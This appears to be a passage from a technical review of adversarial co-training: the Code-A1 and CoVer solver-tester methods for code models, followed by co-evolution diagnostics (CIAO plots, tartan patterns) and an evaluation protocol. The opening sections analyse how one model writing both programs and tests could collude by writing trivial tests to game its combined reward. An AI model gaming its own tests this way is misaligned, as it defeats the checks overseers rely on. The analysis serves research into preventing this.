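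*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model that writes both the program and its tests will collude with itself if it can read the program while writing the tests. It will write trivial tests, because its gains from passing code offset the penalty for weak testing. Hiding the program prevents this, but the model then writes generic tests that miss the program's particular bugs.

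Their own reward formulas illustrate the offset. On a question with no stored tests from earlier rounds, let $p$ be the share of new tests that the program passes and $v$ the share that are valid. The solver earns $p$ and the tester earns $(v + 1 - p)/2$, for a total of

$$\frac{1+v+p}{2}.$$

Valid tests that the program always passes bring the total to its maximum of 1.5.

A single model doesn't necessarily maximise that total, because the training algorithm, GRPO, compares sets of tests with each other and can score them by the tester's reward alone. A trivial set then ranks below a hard, valid one, even if the same model wrote the program. Collusion would be a more direct danger in an evolutionary search that selected whole models by their combined score.

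Wang and colleagues also didn't observe the collusion they describe. Their one-model baseline never sees the program when it writes tests, so none of their runs gave a single model the opportunity to collude.

#### Two models with opposed goals

Code-A1 uses separate solver and tester models that start from the same weights. Each round has four steps:

1. The solver writes eight programs for a question.
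2. The tester reads each program and writes eight sets of five tests for it.
3. The system runs the tests on a correct reference program. It discards tests that crash or repeat others, and corrects any wrong expected answers.
4. The solver's programs face the remaining tests, along with stored tests that earlier programs failed.

The solver's reward is its pass rate, averaged over new and stored tests. Half the tester's reward depends on validity, and a wrong expected answer lowers this half even though the system corrects the test. The other half is higher when the new tests are harder for the program than the stored ones.

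In one example, the task was to find all distinct triplets in a list that add up to a target. The solver's program sometimes returned the same triplet twice, but it passed both the data set's tests and those the tester wrote before training. After training, the tester used lists with many repeated numbers, such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1, which exposed the bug.

The table gives average scores on three programming benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes.

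| Model size | Untrained | Trained on the data set's tests | One model, program hidden | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 51.21 | 56.23 | 55.88 | **56.95** |
| 3B | 60.84 | 65.14 | 64.67 | **66.15** |
| 7B | 68.35 | 70.37 | 70.39 | **70.72** |

Code-A1 did best at every model size, but at 7B it led the one-model version by only 0.33 points. Wang and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so that difference could be due to chance.

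They also removed parts of the 1.5B system. In the next table, test quality is the share of generated tests that are correct multiplied by the share of planted bugs they catch, as a percentage.

| Version | Program score | Test quality |
|---|---|---|
| Code-A1 | **56.95** | **7.14** |
| Tester can't see the program | 55.00 | 5.59 |
| No stored tests | 55.78 | 6.99 |
| Tester doesn't predict the answers | 56.59 | 2.43 |
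| One model, program hidden | 55.88 | 6.76 |

The second and last rows are the closest test of whether using separate models helps, since neither tester sees the program. The separate models did slightly worse on both measures, so separation by itself seems to have had little benefit. Most of the gain came from letting the tester read the program. This fits Wang and colleagues' argument for doing so, but it doesn't show whether a single model could have read the program without colluding.

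Trivial tests can also appear without collusion. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the tester only for validity, it wrote trivial tests because those are the easiest to get right. When they rewarded it only for difficulty, training became unstable and test quality fell to 3.94. Weighting the two goals equally worked best.

### One model with an outside standard

CoVer, a system from September 2026, uses one model as both solver and tester (Nunez and Najafirad, 2026, *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*). The solver's reward is the share of the data set's own tests that its program passes. The tests the model generates don't affect that reward, so writing trivial ones can't raise it. In the terms used earlier, CoVer cuts the interaction channel from tester to solver.

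The tester earns reward for tests that separate better programs from worse ones. The model writes 16 programs for each question and runs them all on each generated test. Let $e$ be a program's result on that test, pass or fail, and $y$ the share of the data set's tests that it passes. The reward is the mutual information between them, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

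$$I(e;y)=\sum_{e,y}P(e,y)\log\frac{P(e,y)}{P(e)\,P(y)}.$$

The test earns this reward only if better programs tend to pass it. Otherwise it earns zero.

For one question, eight of the 16 programs were correct. All eight passed one generated test, and only one incorrect program did, so the test scored 0.685. Another test was valid, but all 16 programs passed it, so it scored zero. CoVer also removes duplicate tests, and it treats tests as duplicates if exactly the same programs pass them, even when their inputs differ.

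The formula can overrate a test when there are few programs. Suppose four programs score 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% on the data set's tests. The formula gives 0.693 to a test that only the best two pass. It gives the same value to a test that only the 40% and 80% programs pass, although that test fails the second-best program and passes the second-worst. This happens because every program has a different score, so the score identifies the program and hence its result on the test. Nunez and Najafirad write that their estimate needs no correction for small samples, but this example suggests that it does. The problem is milder when several programs share each score.

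CoVer raised the average score on five programming benchmarks by 5.8 points for a 7B model and 7.1 for a 14B model. Nunez and Najafirad also tested simpler versions of it on the 7B model.

| Version of the 7B system | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 30.18 |
| Solver training only | 33.51 |
| Tester rewarded when programs pass | 33.91 |
| All-or-nothing measure of correctness | 34.75 |
| No removal of duplicate tests | 34.27 |
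| CoVer | **35.94** |

Training the solver alone produced 3.3 of the 5.8 points, and adding the tester produced 2.4. A second full run scored 0.6 points lower than the first, so the tester's contribution probably isn't chance. But CoVer took 72 GPU-hours, compared with 46 for solver training alone, and some of the difference might disappear if both had the same computing time. Nunez and Najafirad don't report solver-only training at 14B, so the tester's share of the 7.1 points is unknown.

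Rewarding the tester when programs passed its tests added only 0.4 points to solver training. Nunez and Najafirad say in one place that a test earns 1 if every correct program passes it, and in another that it earns the share of all programs that pass. A trivial test earns the maximum reward under both definitions, which would explain the small gain. This isn't collusion either, because the tester benefits from trivial tests whether or not the solver does.

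The trained tester's tests helped distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones on new problems. Among programs that passed all 16 generated tests, 86.8% were correct, compared with 4.2% of those that passed three or fewer. One program that passed all 16 had a bug that appeared only after it copied one list to another, changed one of them and then read the other. None of the generated tests combined those steps, but the data set's tests did.

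### What each remedy leaves open

Code-A1 and CoVer combine several remedies. Each one blocks a different route to uninformative contests.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate parameters | Selection of one model for the combined score of both roles | Two models can still settle on easy contests if that pays both |
| Opposed rewards | A gain for the tester from tests that the solver passes | Impossible or false tests, and disengagement |
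| Outside standard of correctness | Rewards for false tests or for programs that only look correct | Errors that the standard misses |

Giving agents separate parameters does little to prevent collusion when the rewards favour cooperation. The sellers in the pricing experiments learned separately and still kept prices above the competitive level. Self-RedTeam's attacker and defender share weights, but this doesn't make collusion inevitable, because their main rewards sum to zero and making the contest easy can't increase the total.

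Opposed rewards don't protect against bad tests, however. A tester that earns reward whenever a program fails can write a test that expects a wrong answer. Code-A1 relies on a reference program to catch such tests, so its results don't show what separation and opposed rewards could achieve alone.

An outside standard can be a set of opponents instead of a set of answers. Funes, Sklar and colleagues proposed using people on the Internet as the opposing population for programs learning Tron, a game in which players try not to crash into the trails they leave behind. Selection among the programs doesn't change what the people want, although people can still play badly or repetitively.

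Komosinski points out that an objective teacher also removes the advantages of co-evolution, though how much it removes depends on what the teacher can evaluate. Code-A1's reference program can supply the right answer for any input it can process, so the tester can find bugs that the data set's tests miss, as it did with the repeated triplets.

CoVer's standard is narrower because it consists only of the data set's tests. If all 16 programs pass them, every program has the same correctness score, and no generated test can earn a reward, even one that finds a real bug in half of the programs. The tester therefore has no incentive to look for bugs in programs that already pass the data set's tests.

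Both systems need known solutions or tests. Nunez and Najafirad suggest that a later version could estimate correctness from the model's own programs and tests, for instance by majority vote. They warn that it would have to handle errors that the solver and tester share. If both misread a question in the same way, wrong programs would pass wrong tests, and the vote would count them as correct.

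## How can one tell whether a run is really adversarial?

A fitness curve can be misleading evidence of an arms race because it measures each side against an opponent that is also changing. Suppose Red beats Blue with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r-b)})$, where $r$ and $b$ are their respective skill levels.

| | Red's skill | Blue's skill | Red's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Both improve | 3 | 3 | 50% |
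| Both get worse | −3 | −3 | 50% |
| Only Blue gets worse | 0 | −2 | 88% |

The flat curve in the first three rows is the problem already seen with lead scoring. Cliff and Miller's *Visualising Co-evolution with CIAO Plots* warns of it for co-evolution in general. In the last row, Red's curve rises because Blue gets worse, although Red has learned nothing. Blue's decline could come from drift, which is random change that selection doesn't correct.

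A software fault can also look like success. If Kumar and colleagues applied the pure-adversary formula to the zeros that broken rules produced in the shared-pot game, Red received a perfect fitness of 1.0 for contests that nobody played, which may be how the broken rules survived selection.

### Do the two scores move in opposite directions?

A simple test is to correlate the two sides' scores across generations and check whether the scores sum to a constant. It detects games like Reynolds's tag, where the correlation must be −1 and the sum must be 1.

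Kumar and colleagues used this test on their separately scored grid run and found a correlation of +0.088. They don't report the correlation for the runs they consider adversarial, but their published scores are enough to estimate it roughly.

| Run | Correlation | Range of the sum | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, separate scoring | +0.09 | 1.09 to 1.31 | 30 generations |
| Grid, lead scoring, Blue fixed | +0.37 | 0.78 to 1.13 | 7 generations |
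| Grid, pure-adversary scoring, Blue fixed | +0.93 | 0.57 to 0.91 | 6 five-generation averages |
| Shared pot, separate scoring | +0.78 | 0.55 to 1.59 | 10 generations |

By this test, the two runs that rewarded harm look less adversarial than the one that didn't. With only seven generations, the true correlation for lead scoring could be anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.9. The pure-adversary figure is harder to dismiss, though averaging over five generations removes noise and so makes a correlation look stronger. In that run, both scores rose because Red moved from fighting, which had been bad for both sides, towards gathering.

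A strongly negative correlation can also mislead. Red and Blue might live on separate islands, with a storm washing the same amount of driftwood onto one island or the other in each episode. Their scores would have a constant sum and a correlation of −1 because the weather determines both, even though neither side can affect the other.

Time can also be a third cause. Both factions improved during the shared-pot run, so Blue's scores would probably also correlate with the scores of a Red from another run, which trained against a different Blue. Calculating that cross-run correlation is an easy check. If it is as strong as the correlation within the run, the relationship doesn't come from the two sides' interaction.

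A constant sum can also mean that both sides have reached the maximum, as they nearly had in the last ten generations of the shared-pot run.

### Does Red lower the score of a Blue that never changes?

A more direct test is to freeze Blue and play it against every saved version of Red, so that any change in Blue's score comes from Red or from chance. This needs a baseline, such as a Red that does nothing, to show how Blue scores when left alone. The test detects harm that Red causes, but the harm may be incidental. For example, a Red that becomes better at gathering leaves less wood for Blue, so researchers should also count attacks and thefts.

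Scores against a frozen opponent can also improve when the search has produced nothing new. In *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators*, Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2026) evolved the instructions of 12 language-model agents that negotiated over a patent, a territory and a staffing decision. They based selection on each agent's results against its current rivals, and measured progress against a fixed panel of six of the original agents.

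In one version, a language model rewrote an agent's instructions after seeing some of a stronger rival's replies. The population's average score against the panel rose from 0.66 to 0.738 over 40 generations because selection removed weak agents. The rewrites didn't improve the agents, as new agents scored on average 0.001 less than the ones they came from, and the final average was still below the 0.771 scored by the best original agent. When the model instead added short rules drawn from the rival's replies and left the rest of the instructions unchanged, the average reached 0.850, and all three runs passed the best original agent.

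Chong and colleagues also show how easily noise can distort such a comparison. Across nine runs with the same 12 agents and six matches per agent, their estimate of the best original agent's score ranged from 0.737 to 0.880. The highest of 12 noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. When they pooled 54 matches for each agent, the estimate was 0.771.

A better score against the panel doesn't prove that a run is adversarial either. In this negotiation both sides get nothing if they fail to agree, so an agent can improve its own score by reaching deals that also help its opponent. The record therefore also has to include the scores that the panel's members get.

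### Does the behaviour follow the objective?

Researchers can test whether the objective causes the harm by changing only the objective, as in Kumar's comparison of separate scoring with lead scoring on the grid. The pure-adversary run is a less clean comparison because Red started it with five different rules: hunt Blue, steal, identify teammates, avoid friendly fire and do nothing productive.

The test fails when the search can't follow its objective. Red may then behave the same under two objectives, or drift away from what its objective rewards, even though attacking would score higher. In the pure-adversary runs, which illustrate this problem, an evaluation seed is one simulated episode with its own random starting conditions, and Red's fitness is its average score over the seeds.

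| Attacker | Highest fitness | Final fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved, 2 seeds, 30 generations | 0.871 | 0.508 |
| Evolved, 2 seeds, 60 generations | 0.917 | 0.516 |
| Evolved, 5 seeds, 30 generations | 0.873 | 0.825 |
| Hand-written script of 20 lines | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The script shows that much better attacks were possible, at least for agents that know their allies.

The first row exaggerates the decline, because 0.871 is the best of 30 noisy estimates. Averaged over five generations at a time, Red's fitness fell from about 0.73 to 0.51. Over the run, Red's list grew from an average of 5.6 rules to 8.6, and its own score rose from 0.29 to 0.42. Under the published formula, survival can contribute at most 0.3 to that score, so Red must have been completing at least 24% of its building work by the end, even though nothing in its fitness rewarded building.

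#### Noise or habit?

Kumar and colleagues offer two explanations, noisy evaluation and the language model's tendency to write productive rules. As a hypothetical example of noise, suppose a list of hostile rules has a true fitness of 0.85, a more productive revision has 0.75, and scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 across episodes. If the episodes are independent, the productive revision will score higher on average 31% of the time with two episodes per list, 21% with five and 6% with twenty.

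Noise weakens selection, but it doesn't explain why the new rules were productive. When selection is weak, the rules drift towards whatever the language model tends to write. The two explanations are therefore complementary, as Kumar and colleagues also conclude.

They go further and recommend at least five seeds, on the grounds that five eliminated the decline. Their evidence is one run, in which Blue's score rose as high as 0.40, so Red's fitness fell to 0.60 at some point before recovering. Runs with identical settings also differed a great deal. The 60-generation run reached 0.917 in generation 23, while the first two-seed run averaged only 0.648 around that time, so the two must have been separate runs. With so much variation, luck could explain much of the five-seed run's 0.3 advantage at the finish.

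The shared-pot game doesn't settle the question. A pure-adversary Red with two seeds kept its fitness there, scoring 0.822 in the first generation and 0.798 in the last. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the small number of possible actions, which gave the language model fewer productive ones to drift towards. But Blue's score also varied little, between 0.174 and 0.286 in the valid generations, so less noisy evaluations may explain the result instead.

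Two further experiments would distinguish between the explanations. The first would replay the rules from generations 5 and 30 in many new episodes to test whether the search lost a good attacker or never had one. The second would have the language model revise Red's rules with parents chosen at random, to test whether productive rules accumulate without selection.

### Can later versions beat past and unfamiliar opponents?

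When both sides evolve, researchers can save the champion of each generation and test it against opponents it never met during the run. In 1995, Cliff and Miller introduced a standard way to display the results, the CIAO plot ("Current Individual versus Ancestral Opponents"). Each Red champion plays the Blue champions from its own generation and every earlier one, and each result becomes a shaded cell in a triangular grid.

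If Red is improving steadily, its champions beat old opponents more easily than recent ones, and the shading changes smoothly. Cycling should produce diagonal bands. In the next table, Blue's champions play rock, paper and scissors in turn, and each Red champion plays whatever beats Blue's current champion.

| Red's generation | Blue 0 | Blue 1 | Blue 2 | Blue 3 | Blue 4 | Blue 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
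| 0 | **Win** | | | | | |
| 1 | Loss | **Win** | | | | |
| 2 | Draw | Loss | **Win** | | | |
| 3 | **Win** | Draw | Loss | **Win** | | |
| 4 | Loss | **Win** | Draw | Loss | **Win** | |
| 5 | Draw | Loss | **Win** | Draw | Loss | **Win** |

The wins line up diagonally because each result depends only on how many generations separate the two champions. Red's fitness curve would show only wins.

#### Tartan

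Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, found 22 published CIAO plots. Eight showed smooth progress, four showed no progress, and ten were an irregular patchwork that they call tartan. None had the regular diagonal bands expected from cycling, although some researchers had taken tartan plots as evidence of it.

To find out what produces tartan patterns in plots of co-evolution, one study evolved two populations to play rock-paper-scissors. In the first experiment, a strategy consisted of the probabilities of playing rock, paper and scissors, and mutations changed these slightly. The populations cycled through strategies about every 40 generations, and the plot had diagonal bands, which became clear after some image processing.

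In the second experiment, strategies were small programs that chose each move based on the opponent's last one. A mutation tended to change either nothing or a player's whole behaviour, so a population could stay stuck on one strategy for a long time and then switch suddenly. The populations still cycled, but irregularly, and the plot showed a tartan pattern.

The third experiment used the same programs but picked parents at random rather than by score, and its plot was also tartan. The pattern can therefore come either from opponents that keep responding to each other or from two populations that are drifting independently.

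Cartlidge and Bullock could tell an irregular cycle from random selection by plotting when each population's champion mostly played a certain move. In the irregular cycle, rock on one side was always followed by paper on the other, although two times out of eight paper appeared without rock before it. Under random selection, one population's move did not help predict the other's. They show only one typical run of each kind, so it isn't clear how reliable the method is. The method also requires knowing which events to look for, which is easy in rock-paper-scissors and harder with written rules. Cliff and Miller welcomed the critique and called for better methods.

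#### Better than its ancestors, or better overall?

Even a plot that shows smooth progress covers only the opponents from one run. Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, distinguishes three kinds of progress by the opponents used to compare a new individual with its ancestors:

- Local progress means doing better against current opponents. Selection directly produces only this kind.
- Historical progress means doing better against all the opponents that the run has produced so far. A CIAO plot measures this.
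- Global progress means doing better against all possible opponents, which is usually what a designer wants.

A CIAO plot can't establish global progress, because the old opponents shaped the population, so they aren't held-out data. The 1998 robots that evolved against an archive made historical progress without a matching gain in global progress.

Miconi recommends testing champions against opponents from separate runs. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon did this with creatures that competed for a cube, as in Sims's experiment. They ran 500 generations and saved only every tenth champion, which cut the number of test contests by 99%.

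A champion from around generation 110 beat all 50 of the saved opponents from its own run, including those that evolved long after it. Its population still replaced it with a creature that did slightly better against the current opponent, and soon began to lose. The population had made local progress at the expense of historical progress. The champions from around generations 340 and 360 also beat all 50, so no test within the run could distinguish them from the earlier champion. When the tests added opponents from a second run, the two later champions beat nearly all 150, while the earlier one beat far fewer.

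Tests against unfamiliar opponents can also miss weaknesses. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* describes a simulated predator that could catch most prey from other runs. But one prey robot moved back and forth in a way that made the predator spin on the spot instead of catching it. The weakness would not have shown up in tests without that prey, and averaging the results over a large panel of opponents would have hidden it.

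These tests also measure skill rather than opposition. A Red that only gathers will score better against every Blue, old or new, as it learns to gather faster.

### A protocol

The first four steps below test whether Red has become an adversary, and the last two test whether the two sides are in an arms race.

1. **Check the channel.** Play Blue against a Red that does nothing and against a hand-written attacker. If Blue scores the same against both, find out whether any action by Red can affect it before starting a search.
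2. **Measure the noise.** Replay one pairing at least 20 times to estimate the standard deviation σ. With $K$ episodes per candidate, the standard error of the difference between two candidates is $\sigma\sqrt{2/K}$. If σ is 0.2 and a difference of 0.1 matters, 32 episodes bring the error down to 0.05. To save computing time, use fewer episodes at first and retest only the leading candidates.
3. **Change one thing.** Run separate scoring, lead scoring and random selection from the same starting rules, at least five times each. Save every version, both sides' raw scores and the number of attacks and thefts.
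4. **Replay against a frozen Blue.** Use new random seeds. Lead scoring has made Red more adversarial if it lowers Blue's score further than separate scoring does, by clearly more than runs with the same objective differ from each other. The runs with random selection show what the language model's revisions do by themselves.
5. **Test champions from runs where both sides evolve.** Play every tenth champion against earlier and later opponents from its own run and against opponents from other runs. Report the worst results as well as the average.
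6. **Look for responses.** Check whether a change in one side's behaviour regularly precedes a particular change in the other's, and whether this happens more often than under random selection.
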